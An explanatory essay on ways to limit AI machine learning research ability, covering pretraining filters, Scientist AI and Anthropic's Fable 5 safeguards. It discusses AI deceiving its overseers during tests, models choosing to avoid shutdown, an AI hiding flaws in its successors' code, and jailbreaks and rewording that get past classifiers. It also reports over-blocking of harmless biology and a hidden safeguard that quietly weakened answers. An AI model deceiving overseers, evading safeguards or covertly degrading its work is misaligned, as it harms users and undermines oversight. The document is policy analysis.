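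Machine learning text probably teaches a model a good deal that is useful in other sciences, because machine learning overlaps with the statistics, linear algebra, optimisation and scientific programming that most of them need. A crystallographer fits the positions of atoms to X-ray measurements by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce an error, much as a training program adjusts weights. An epidemiologist who sets aside part of a dataset to test a forecast is using a technique that is standard in both machine learning and statistics. Thousands of ordinary scientific papers contain such passages, and a classifier has to either keep or remove each one.

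If a developer drops only papers classified as machine learning, the model will still learn much of the subject from statistics textbooks, programming manuals and the methods sections of biology papers. If the developer also drops statistics, optimisation and numerical code, the model will know much less machine learning but will be of little use to a crystallographer. Shilov and colleagues found a similar trade-off between a narrow and a wide filter for biology. Their own method, which steers the knowledge into separate weights, removed more biology than either filter and did less damage to medicine and chemistry than the wide one. Steering therefore looks more promising than filtering for a subject as entangled with others as machine learning.

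However, steering works by separating what is specific to a subject from what it shares with others. Roland and colleagues left general research papers and mainstream programming languages in the core, so their four modules contained only specialised material. A machine learning module built this way might hold the details of Transformers and learning-rate schedules, while the core kept statistics, calculus and Python. Keeping these in the core would help other sciences, but the model would also retain much of what a machine learning researcher uses every day. Roland and colleagues warn that it may be impossible for any method to cleanly separate an unwanted ability from a wanted one when the two overlap heavily. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists this as an open question for filtering too.

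Labelling errors would make the problem worse. Shilov and colleagues note that when the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous biology, only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. Separating machine learning from statistics is surely no easier. Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in labelling errors made their filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but the model then loses more ability in other subjects.

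Putting the model's machine learning knowledge in a module that can be switched on and off could at least limit which scientists lose the model's help with machine learning. The developer could turn the module on for an approved laboratory that needs to train networks on its cell data, and leave it off for everyone else. That laboratory's model would then have its full machine learning research ability.

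### Facts and research skill

These experiments all remove knowledge of a subject and mostly measure the result by how well the model answers factual questions or predicts text. Machine learning research also depends on general reasoning and coding. A model that had never seen the word "Transformer" could still design a controlled experiment and debug a program, because it would have learned those skills from physics, medicine and ordinary software.

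O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise facts because these come from a small number of documents. They say it works poorly for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Research skill is probably more like these tendencies than like precise facts. Rathi and Radford filter with a classifier that looks for text containing medical knowledge. They point out that the text that most improves a skill may not mention the subject at all, in which case it would pass through the filter.

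Filtering pretraining text also does nothing about post-training, which would presumably make a filtered model better at research, much as reasoning training improved DeepSeek-R1 across the sciences. O'Brien and colleagues left out post-training, and Roland and colleagues do not know whether it would strengthen or weaken the separation between their modules.

Removing machine learning knowledge would hardly affect some of the work that makes AI cheaper. Speeding up a kernel such as TriMul takes knowledge of graphics chips and arithmetic, which a model can get from programming manuals. But a model that had not learned the research literature might waste weeks on training methods that researchers abandoned in 2019. Removal would probably slow the model most in choosing what to try.

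### A model with a textbook in its prompt

A user can also supply the missing facts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were hard for non-experts without the abstracts, but the filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, because they could find the answer in it.

That test shows only that a filtered model can look something up. A model given a machine learning textbook would have to understand a method from one chapter, combine it with another and apply both to a problem the book does not cover. Nobody has tested this on a filtered model, and one with 6.9 billion weights would probably fail whatever its training data. A frontier model might well succeed. Rathi and Radford warn that sufficiently capable models could learn a removed subject from a few examples in the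 prompt or from a search tool.

Research agents such as Robin and The AI Scientist already look up papers as part of their work. An agent with the same tools and a gap in its knowledge of machine learning would not need a user to supply the textbook, because it could find one itself. Keeping the subject out of its reach would mean controlling its searches and its prompts as well, which is a job for safety classifiers. (Whether a strong enough AI would need the books at all, or could rediscover the subject unaided, is a separate dispute.)

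O'Brien and colleagues found one partial remedy, circuit breaking, which is extra training that scrambles a model's internal processing of unwanted text. Filtered models with this training failed the questions even when given the abstract. But no model withstood further training on the subject combined with a supplied abstract. Applied to machine learning, circuit breaking would probably also stop the model from understanding a biology paper that involved training a neural network.

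O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can find dangerous information about biological weapons, people could find it without the model, so the model adds little. This argument does not apply to machine learning, because nearly all of the field's literature is public and the worry is how much research thousands of copies of a model could do with it.

The same weakness could help other sciences. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could give the model a library on the removed subject when it works for trusted users, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest for biology. For a cancer laboratory, the library might include a manual on classifying cells with machine learning but nothing on training language models. The model would probably use the manual less fluently than one that had learned the subject in pretraining.

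### Training the knowledge back in

Anyone who has the weights can also train the model on the missing subject. The models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of text on hazardous biology, more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards. But 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of what the models were originally trained on. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing. For their own largest protein model, $47 to $79 was enough to restore the lost performance.

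In biology, a shortage of suitable text may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the dataset and tests they relied on cost more than $200,000 to make, and that truly dangerous material would be harder to collect. Machine learning has no such shortage, because researchers post tens of thousands of papers a year that anyone can download. Restoring a frontier model's machine learning knowledge would cost far more than $100, since the cost rises with model size, but still a small fraction of the cost of training the model from scratch.

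A company worried about outsiders could keep the weights secret. If it is worried about a feedback loop inside the company, removing machine learning knowledge works only as long as the company wants it to. Rathi and Radford even count it as an advantage that a developer could restore a filtered subject fairly efficiently and offer the full model to trusted users.

### The case for leaving out machine learning papers

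The AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed this in *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023) because of the risk of deception, rather than the feedback loop. An AI with goals its developers did not intend might try to deceive them during testing. To succeed, it would need to know how training works, what its overseers look for and how they might inspect its internal workings. Most of that information is in the training data. The crudest remedy would be to leave out the machine learning papers on arXiv, where most researchers in the field post their work, and the main online forums about AI safety. Millidge guessed that this would remove about 80% of the relevant material.

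Millidge considered whether removing this material would harm a model's general ability, since training on code seems to improve reasoning and machine learning papers might do the same. Millidge doubted that dropping the forums would matter, because they make up only a small part of the data, but was less sure about the papers. If the harm turned out to be noticeable, Millidge thought developers should accept it.

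The main argument against removing this knowledge is that developers want AI to help with safety research, most of which consists of training and testing models. A model that has never read about machine learning would be a poor assistant for that work. Anthropic's Claude agents, for example, made their progress on supervising stronger models by designing machine learning experiments, and a limit on machine learning research ability would have removed that skill along with the dangerous one.

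Millidge's answer is to proceed in stages. The developer trains a model without machine learning material, checks that it is safe, and only then trains a copy on safety research under close supervision. This addresses the worry about deception reasonably well, since the first model would face its tests without knowing how they work. It does little to prevent a feedback loop, because the copy could again do machine learning research. It also works only if the developer can tell from those tests whether the first model is safe.

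Chen and colleagues suggest a narrower filter that would remove only AI research papers describing how a model might cheat, scheme or sabotage its work. This would spare statistics and most of machine learning, so it would barely reduce a model's ability to do machine learning research.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing the proposal in *Alignment Pretraining*. They removed documents that discuss AI, from news to science fiction, and trained a model with 6.9 billion weights on the remaining 90.7% of the pretraining data. They then described situations to the model and asked it to choose between an acceptable action and a bad one, such as avoiding shutdown. The filtered model chose the bad action 31% of the time, compared with 45% for an unfiltered one. Keeping all the data and adding stories about well-behaved AI lowered the figure to 9%. They deliberately kept basic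 knowledge of AI in the training data and did not measure skill at machine learning.

### An experiment on machine learning itself

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that removes machine learning research ability and then measures what happens to other sciences. Cost is part of the reason. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments on pretraining data as expensive, error-prone and slow to give results. Each of Tice and colleagues' training runs used about 20,000 hours of H100 chip time, which would cost roughly $80,000 at the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume.

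A university could perhaps raise that much, but a model of that size cannot do useful research in any field, so there would be no research ability to remove. Similarly, Rathi and Radford chose medicine because they could not afford models large enough to show dangerous abilities. A proper test would need two models near the frontier, one trained with the machine learning literature and one without, and only a few companies can train models that large.

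In a smaller experiment, researchers could repeat Roland and colleagues' work at 5 billion weights with a fifth module for machine learning, and measure how well the model predicts papers in statistics, genomics and plasma physics with that module on and off. If turning it off barely changed those predictions, machine learning would be easier to separate from other sciences than its overlap with statistics suggests. The experiment would settle whether machine learning knowledge can be separated, but not whether skill can.

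At the frontier, the two models would have to attempt real research tasks, with the literature included in the prompt in some trials but not others. The biology tasks should include some that need no neural network, such as choosing doses for a drug experiment, and some that do, such as labelling half a million cells. If cell labelling were the only biology task to get worse, the developer would have removed machine learning about as cleanly as possible, but the laboratory would still need another way to label its cells.

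## Building an AI that knows only one science

A laboratory with half a million cells to label can use a small program trained only to identify cell types instead of a general AI model. Such a program will never invent a training method for AI. Developers who find it too hard to remove machine learning ability from a general model could build more of these programs instead of building a general model at all. How much science they would give up depends on how much a system can do when it knows only one field.

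### What goes in and what comes out

AlphaFold, whose developers won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024, predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence. It learned from public databases of genetic sequences and measured protein structures, which scientists had been filling since the 1970s and 1980s. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describes several other single-science systems that learned from measurements or simulations instead of text.

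| System | Learned from | Produces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | measured protein structures, genetic sequences | protein shapes | floppy regions, proteins unlike any it has seen |
| Evo2 | DNA from all domains of life | likely effects of mutations, new DNA | illnesses that several mutations cause together |
| MatterGen | simulated properties of materials | candidate materials | laboratories may be unable to make most of them |
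| GenCast | a reconstruction of past weather | weather forecasts | chaos limits how far ahead it can see |

None of these systems can design an AI, because they cannot take in the problem or express an answer. AlphaFold, for example, takes in chains of amino acids and outputs atomic positions, so a user cannot describe a learning rate to it or get a training program back. A general model's safeguards can fail and expose its ability to do machine learning research, but AlphaFold has no such ability. Someone who retrained Evo2 on code and research papers would in effect be training a new language model.

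Single-science systems can still be dangerous in their own field. Evo2 writes new DNA, and the Institute for Progress warns that people could use such models to design harmful viruses.

Some of these models are also expensive to train. Evo2's final training run used 2,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and would have cost about $10 million if Nvidia had not provided them. At $4 per chip-hour, $10 million buys 2.5 million chip-hours, or about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations at a typical working speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ per second. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, so a successor to Evo2 would probably need an exception. GenCast cost about $10,000 to train and would fall below the level at which monitoring starts.

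### The work they leave to others

Each of these systems does one part of one step in the research loop. If AlphaFold had been the only AI in the search for an eye drug, its latest version, which predicts how drugs bind to proteins, could have helped to compare candidates once somebody had chosen a protein to target. Robin read the literature, suggested a mechanism behind the disease and recommended the next experiment. With only AlphaFold, scientists would have had to do all of that themselves, as they did until a few years ago.

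Faster prediction also helps only where slow prediction was holding research back. MatterGen can propose new materials far faster than anyone can make them, and making one can take years.

Many laboratories now combine general and specialised AI. Science|Business, a news service on research policy, reported in June 2026 on an analysis by Bengüsu Özcan of the Arq Foundation, a think tank in Brussels. Özcan describes "AI scientists" built on general language models, which call specialised models when needed. Without a general model, people would have to coordinate the specialised ones. These systems still fail systematically at some scientific tasks, partly because scientists rarely write down the messy daily work that an AI would have to learn from.

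### An AI that learns only medicine

A more ambitious single-science system would reason about a whole field and suggest what to try next. In *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* (September 2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) considered how someone might build one. MIRI imagined a world where one international project does all frontier AI development and has orders to stop at the first warning sign.

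The project would have a weak AI read medical papers and translate them into a special-purpose language that expresses medical facts and little else. A second AI would learn from those facts alone. It would never read about human psychology, the wider world or the idea of reprogramming itself. MIRI would not train the second AI directly on research papers, because they contain too many clues about the people who wrote them.

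The case for trying this rests on four claims:

- Some subjects make an AI dangerous sooner than medicine does. MIRI's guesses include programming, AI research, human psychology and game theory.
- An AI that keeps getting better at medicine will eventually become generally intelligent, and a sufficiently powerful AI could work out machine learning for itself.
- Before that happens, the AI might find cures for cancer and many diseases of ageing.
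- The people in charge would stop at the first warning sign.

MIRI advises against the project, which it calls extremely dangerous. It expects that most ways of carrying out the project would kill everyone if they produced a powerful AI, and it would trust perhaps ten people in the world to run it. MIRI would prefer that governments halt frontier development.

### Turning papers into bare facts

The translation looks feasible, since language models are already good at extracting findings from papers. Deciding what counts as a bare fact is harder. Two trials of the same drug may give conflicting results, perhaps because one was small or because the manufacturer paid for it. If the weak AI chooses one result, the second AI inherits its mistakes. If it passes on both with enough detail to judge them, the second AI also learns that companies exist and have reasons to exaggerate.

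Medicine also includes a good deal of psychology. Doctors running a trial don't tell patients whether they are getting the drug or a placebo, because patients who expect to feel better often report that they do. An AI could hardly interpret the results of a trial without knowing this.

A narrow education would probably make the AI worse at medicine as well. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that the leading models are generalists because learning about many subjects lets a system reason by analogy between them. In the filtering experiments, removing one subject often made models worse at the subjects closest to it, and MIRI's method would remove nearly all the subjects close to medicine at once.

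MIRI's claim that some subjects become dangerous sooner than others is easy to accept for machine learning research, because an AI that has studied programming and AI papers can help build its successor long before one that has studied only anatomy. But an AI taught only medicine could not write programs to analyse its data, as Robin can, so it would be better at theorising from what it had read than at assisting with research.

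### Whether it could rediscover machine learning

According to the rediscovery argument, keeping machine learning out of an AI's training data only delays the AI's discovery of it. People invented the field without a textbook, so a sufficiently powerful AI could too. Pharmacologists already use the field's central idea, adjusting numbers to reduce an error, when they fit a curve to the effects of different doses. An AI that was much better at pharmacology than any human might well work out machine learning from there.

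However, getting from that idea to modern language models took people decades of experiments on computers. They learned much of what they know by trial and error, such as which gains on a small model carry over to a large one. An AI with no computer to experiment on would probably rediscover the principles long before the practical knowledge. This protection would weaken if the laboratory let the AI write and run programs to analyse its data.

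MIRI does not estimate how powerful an AI would have to be to work out machine learning for itself, and it cites no experiment. Researchers could look for evidence by training models of several sizes on text that excludes machine learning, then asking each to devise a way for a program to learn from examples. If the larger models came steadily closer to a working method, a developer could roughly estimate the size at which excluding machine learning from the training text would no longer keep a model from discovering it.

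### How much medicine comes first

The hope of curing cancer before the AI becomes general is the least certain part of the argument. MIRI would call off the project if the AI showed the kind of warning sign that Claude 3 Opus, a general model, routinely showed in 2024. The newer models behind systems such as Robin had probably passed that point, so their discoveries are poor evidence of what an AI could do before reaching it. Single-science systems, which are safely below that point, have predicted protein structures and helped design candidate drugs, but they have not cured cancer.

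A medicine-only AI might get further than a general model before showing the first warning sign. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that AI models seem to pick up drives such as self-preservation partly by imitating the people who wrote their training text. An AI that had read only bare facts would have nobody to imitate. But training it to succeed at medical tasks could still give it goals, and it might show fewer signs of trouble if it had never learned to discuss itself.

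Slow laboratory and clinical tests limit what a smarter AI could add to medicine, but they also make it more important to choose the right tests. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) argues that choosing them will take AI that can reason over biomedical knowledge for days to months and learn from sparse, delayed and noisy results. Those abilities sound a lot like the general intelligence MIRI wants to avoid.

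Aguirre (2024) was more optimistic, arguing in *Close the Gates* that people can get nearly all the benefits they want from AI without going far beyond the models of the time, which took about 10²⁵ operations to train. Aguirre had no measurements to support this, but later results fit it fairly well. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about half as many operations to train, and with TTT-Discover it beat the best human results in mathematics and single-cell analysis, but also in an AI engineering task. A ceiling on general ability can therefore allow a lot of science, though it also allows some machine learning research.

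Whether an AI below the danger point can solve a medical problem therefore depends on the problem. It can clearly predict a protein's shape. It may not be able to work out from thousands of contradictory papers why a disease develops, and curing most cancers probably requires work of that sort.

MIRI itself has little faith that the people in charge would stop. It thinks AI companies usually respond to a warning sign by trying one fix after another until the sign disappears, which favours AIs that hide their problems. The imagined project at least has no competitors, unlike any real AI company in 2026.

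### General models against specialised ones

The case for single-science systems is weaker if general models will soon do the same work better. Some observers expect this because of the "bitter lesson" of machine learning, the observation that general methods that improve with more computing power tend to overtake methods designed for one domain.

The Institute for Progress replies that specialised models are useful now and that general models will need the same scientific datasets anyway. Özcan similarly argues that a modest physics model trained on measurements from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, would be worth more than the best model without them. Tools such as AlphaFold also need far less computing power than frontier models. Digital Science's *The data foundation for natural law models* claims that specialised models produce results that general language models can't,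 but the company sells research software and data, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

FirstPrinciples, an organisation that wants to build an AI for physics alone, points out that human researchers also specialise. But physicists learn to read, argue and often program before they specialise, so their careers are at least as good an argument for a general model with extra training in physics.

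Few direct comparisons test general and specialised models on the same task, and they don't settle the matter. In Anthropic's gene-therapy test, recent Claude models did better by reasoning alone than a simple use of the protein model ESM-2. This favours general models, although a specialist might have got more out of ESM-2. But in 2025 GPT-5 did badly at working out molecules' structures from their spectra, which seems a natural task for a specialised model. GenCast's main rivals are conventional weather models, so its success does not show how it would compare with a general AI.

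In some of the best recent results, including Claude Mythos 5's cell-matching model and ERA's forecasts of hospital admissions, a general model built a specialised one. If this continues, who builds the specialised models will matter more than which type of model is better at a given task.

So far, building an AI for a single science has taken people who know both machine learning and that science. John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, has a doctorate in theoretical chemistry. The Institute for Progress wants governments to train more such people, and it warns that developers have already taken on most of the easy problems. A general AI could do much of this work, but only with the machine learning skills that a limit would take away. A government that blocked those skills and told scientists to rely on single-science systems would also slow the development of new ones.

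Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggest having a general AI write training examples in one field, then training a narrow AI on them. The narrow AI would gain some of the general AI's skill but none of its knowledge of hacking or persuasion. A company could give the narrow AI to every hospital without handing out the general one. However, the general AI would still exist, and the company could use it for AI research.

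### Limiting goals instead of subjects

Bengio's main proposal is Scientist AI, which would learn about everything but have no goals and no power to act. In *AI Scientists*, he compared it to a theoretical physicist who reads the whole literature and never does an experiment. The AI would answer questions with probabilities and produce theories that explain the data.

To answer a question, the system averages over the theories that could be true:

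P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) · P(theory | data)

Suppose the evidence gives a 70% chance that a drug shrinks tumours and a 30% chance that it does nothing. A new trial would have a 60% chance of success if the drug works and a 10% chance if it does not. The system should then give the trial a 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 45% chance of success. Nobody could list every theory, so a neural network would learn to approximate such answers.

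Bengio's training data would distinguish "someone claimed that this drug works" from "this drug works". Most text would be entered as claims, with details such as the source and date, and the system would have to work out how likely each claim is to be true. MIRI would remove information about the people behind the papers, but Bengio would keep it as evidence, which makes it easier to deal with two trials that disagree.

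Training would reward the system only for explaining a fixed set of data, never for what happens after it gives an answer. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, this training is very unlikely to produce a system that does serious harm because of hidden goals. To do such harm, the system would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in the training pushes it to do that. The proof does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or larger agents built around the system.

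The Scientist AI design would not limit the system's ability to do machine learning research. LawZero, the nonprofit whose research Bengio directs, wants to separate preferences from understanding "of arbitrary depth and scope". LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) names cybersecurity and AI safety alongside medicine and climate change as fields the system should speed up. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list helping to build even smarter AI more safely as one of Scientist AI's three main uses.

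The method for choosing experiments would work as well for AI as for medicine. The system would choose the experiment with the largest expected reduction in its uncertainty. If two theories of a disease are equally likely, a test that would show which is true provides one bit of information, and a test that would come out the same under both provides none. The same calculation can identify the most informative training run for a new learning-rate schedule. This could speed up AI research even if the system did not act on its own, because people or ordinary software could carry out the runs.

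Scientist AI might make such research more trustworthy. Bengio worries that a deceptive AI could hide flaws in its successors' code that help them escape human control, and he told 80,000 Hours that any AI that does AI research must be honest. Using an honest AI addresses the fear that each generation of AI will shape the next in ways people do not notice, but not the fear that progress will outrun safety testing. A better research tool could make the second problem worse.

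The system is also far from ready. LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia had donated computing power to help train and test the system's core components. Bengio now wants to extend the design to an agent, which would need about as much computing power as the leading models. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, notes that critics doubt the approach would be as sound in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter.

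A developer could still use Scientist AI to enforce a limit. The design includes a guardrail that estimates the harm an answer might cause and withholds the answer if the risk is too high. If the developer set it to treat faster AI progress as a harm, it would withhold answers to some machine learning questions. Like any safety classifier, it might also block some biologists' questions by mistake.

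## Blocking machine learning requests at the point of use

In June 2026, Anthropic limited how much Claude Fable 5, then the most capable model on general sale, would help customers develop frontier language models. The model kept everything it had learned about machine learning but answered these requests less well than it could have. Anthropic blocked biology requests on the same model far more widely, so the two subjects can also be compared.

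### A safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 came out on 9 June. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced that questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Fable's answers) would go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This would happen in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and users would be notified each time.

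Anthropic had also added a safeguard against frontier language model development, and this one gave no notice. The company described it in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, the document that reports its safety tests. Critics found the paragraph within hours, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. The safeguard applied to requests such as building a pretraining pipeline, writing the software that spreads a training run over many machines, or designing AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer them, only less well. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a post by the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, quotes the methods that Anthropic named:

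- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
- A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers, v, that software adds to the model's internal state h while it works, so that h becomes h + α · v. The strength is α, and a well-chosen v shifts the answers in a particular direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, which a developer can attach to the model for some requests and not for others.

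Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations (quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). If those organisations had each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have affected about 30% or more of their requests. The real share was probably lower, because AI developers probably send far more traffic than the average customer. Still, a limit that affects little traffic overall can affect a large share of a few users' requests.

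Anthropic said it worried that Fable 5 would speed up other developers, who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a contract does little to stop people willing to break it. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in the system card that it is unsure how severe the risk is.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation for the secrecy. People can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a blocked request until one version gets through, using the notices to check whether each attempt worked. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic thought it could aim a hidden one more narrowly, with very few false positives, and release the model sooner.

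Open-source researchers protested, and so did safety experts who usually side with the company. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the view that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Lambert wrote that he could no longer trust the best model in the world to help him build models.

A hidden limit is also a particular problem for science. Suppose a biologist asks for help comparing two ways of training a cell classifier, and the safeguard weakens the answer by mistake. The biologist may conclude that the better method doesn't work and would have no reason to check.

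On 10 June Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible, and on 11 June it revised the system card. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8, with a notice. The company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, so the 0.03% estimate may not hold for the visible version. The change was probably still better for scientists, because someone who sees a notice can reword the request, try another model or complain.

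### How the classifier and the fallback work

A safety classifier is itself a product of machine learning, and its developer has to teach it which requests to restrict. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company did this for biology. Staff wrote a set of rules, called a constitution, that separates restricted requests from permitted ones, and asked internal and external experts to comment on it. Staff then produced training examples based on the rules, retrained the classifier on them, and checked that it still flagged dangerous requests.

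No classifier perfectly separates dangerous requests from harmless ones, so a developer has to choose between letting more dangerous requests through and blocking more harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately leaves a safety margin, so it blocks some requests that are very likely harmless.

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check the user's question and everything else the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A research agent could therefore trigger a block by opening a paper on a blocked topic, even if its user had asked about something else.

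What happens to a flagged request depends on how the customer uses the model. In Anthropic's apps, Opus answers the request in the same conversation, and a label shows which model replied. The conversation then stays with Opus unless the user switches back to Fable. If they do, the classifier may flag the conversation again because it still contains the original request.

Companies that build their own software on Claude get automatic fallback only if they set it up. Otherwise, a blocked request stops, and Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* explains that the reply includes a code for the classifier responsible. An agent left running overnight in a laboratory might stop before morning if nobody has switched fallback on.

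With fallback, the user loses only the difference in ability between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, which could still write a good deal of training code. A refusal would take away all help with the subject. Fallback therefore makes false positives less harmful to scientists, but it also weakens the limit, since competitors can still get help from Opus. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the classifiers catch most requests, so Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8.

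People can also try jailbreaking, which means disguising a request so that the classifier misses it. In an episode separate from the dispute over machine learning, one such technique led the American government to impose export controls on Fable 5. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the model returned around 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases.

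### Which machine learning requests the limit covers

By mid-October 2026, Anthropic described the restricted category for Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, as "a narrow set of frontier LLM [large language model] development tasks". Its examples were distributed training infrastructure, AI chip design, and kernel writing for certain non-standard chips. In June the examples had included pretraining pipelines but not kernels. Neither list is complete, so the different examples do not prove that the category changed.

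Most of the machine learning that other sciences need seems to fall outside this category. A biologist who tunes an existing model on cell data is not developing a frontier language model, and neither is a team that designs a new network for proteins. Speeding up the TriMul kernel on Nvidia's chips would probably be permitted too, because those chips are standard for this work, but a team with unusual chips might have more trouble.

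But the category also leaves out much of machine learning research. None of Anthropic's examples covers training two small models to test whether the learning rate should fall faster. The examples mostly concern the engineering needed for very large training runs, and Anthropic says the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI research. The narrow scope makes the limit easier on other sciences, but a limit on machine learning research ability would have to be much broader.

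It is unclear whether the category still applies to Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. The product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, describes safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry but does not mention frontier model development. It also advertises the model for machine learning, where it can run ablations (tests that remove one component at a time) and keep adjusting a system to improve its score.

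The omission is only weak evidence that Anthropic has dropped the restriction, because the company also left it out of its list of safeguards when it launched Fable 5. In September, Anthropic again gave only biology and cybersecurity as examples when it summarised the safeguards on Fable 5.1, although its help page shows that the machine learning category applied to that model too. A restriction limited to the narrow category would also permit the advertised uses, since a customer can run ablations on a small model without building infrastructure for a large one.

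### A much wider block on biology

Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained in June that Fable 5 would not help people working on AI for cancer or Alzheimer's disease. As written, the rule about frontier language models did not cover such work, but the biology safeguard would have blocked many of these researchers from using Fable 5 anyway.

At launch, Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* gives "What is protein?" as an example of how strict the filters were. Anthropic knew that many harmless questions would go to the weaker model, but waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

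The reason was misuse. Anthropic judged that the underlying model could help expert teams develop new biological weapons faster and with a better chance of success. It concluded that the model could not yet replace the world's leading specialists, though this was much less clear than for earlier models.

Dangerous and useful biology are also hard to tell apart. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it is meant to stop. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the components of a snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply. A classifier given only a question about the venom cannot determine whether the person asking wants to treat patients or poison someone.

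In early August, Anthropic introduced a narrower classifier that sent about 85% fewer biology questions to the weaker fallback model in the company's tests. Fable 5 could now explain a blood test, help a student with cell biology and assist doctors with more of their clinical work. Anthropic still advised against using Fable 5 for professional biology or drug development, because the classifier still blocked much of virology, toxicology and the design of drugs and other molecules. Those requests went to Opus 5, a newer fallback model.

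| | Frontier language model development | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | speeding up developers with weaker safeguards | help with biological weapons |
| At launch in June | hidden weakening, about 0.03% of traffic | visible fallback for almost all queries |
| By October | visible fallback for a narrow set of engineering tasks | visible fallback for much of virology, toxicology and drug design |
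| Special access | none listed with Fable 5.2 | vetted life scientists can apply |

In this case, a cancer laboratory lost far more from the block on biology than from the one on machine learning. A government that wanted AI to speed up medicine could exempt medicine from its rules on AI research, but companies might still withhold their best models from biologists.

Outside biology, the safeguards seem to have reduced performance only slightly. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on. Mythos 5.2, the same model with some safeguards lifted, scored 75.3%. The difference is too small to mean much. On a biology test of designing proteins that bind to a target, Anthropic reports a score of 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 but no score for Fable 5.2.

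### Access for vetted biologists

Anthropic has tried to make up for the block by giving approved biologists separate access. In late August, it offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but biologists and chemists could use only Opus models for their research. The company was also working with the American government on a programme to let life scientists use its Mythos models, and had enrolled the first participants.

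This became the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser restrictions on biology. Anthropic had expanded the programme by November, when it published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and organisations doing biomedical research could apply for Mythos 5.2. A drug company that could use only a fallback model in June may therefore have Anthropic's best public model for biology by now. A small laboratory that has not applied, or is still waiting for approval, would get Opus 5 for the same questions.

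The product page for Fable 5.2 lists verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences but none for machine learning. Checking who someone is helps more in biology, because the danger there comes mainly from people with bad intentions, and a known vaccine laboratory is unlikely to have them. A feedback loop in AI can occur without bad intentions, since a company that passes every check and uses the model exactly as promised would still speed up AI development.

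Vetting could still help scientists in other fields. A developer could approve a laboratory that trains neural networks to label cells and has no plans to build a frontier model or the computing power to do so. Such vetting resembles an application exemption, except that the developer decides who qualifies instead of a government.

### Rare targets and false positives

The machine learning category was narrow, which probably also kept its mistakes few. The following example uses invented numbers to show the effect.

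Suppose customers send a million requests, and 200 of them are real attempts to develop a frontier language model. A classifier catches 90% of these attempts, so it flags 180 and misses 20. It also wrongly flags 0.01% of the other 999,800 requests, which is about 100. It therefore flags 280 requests in total, or 0.028% of the traffic, which is close to Anthropic's estimate for the original safeguard. About 64% of the flags are correct.

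In general, the share of flags that are correct is

b · s / (b · s + (1 − b) · f)

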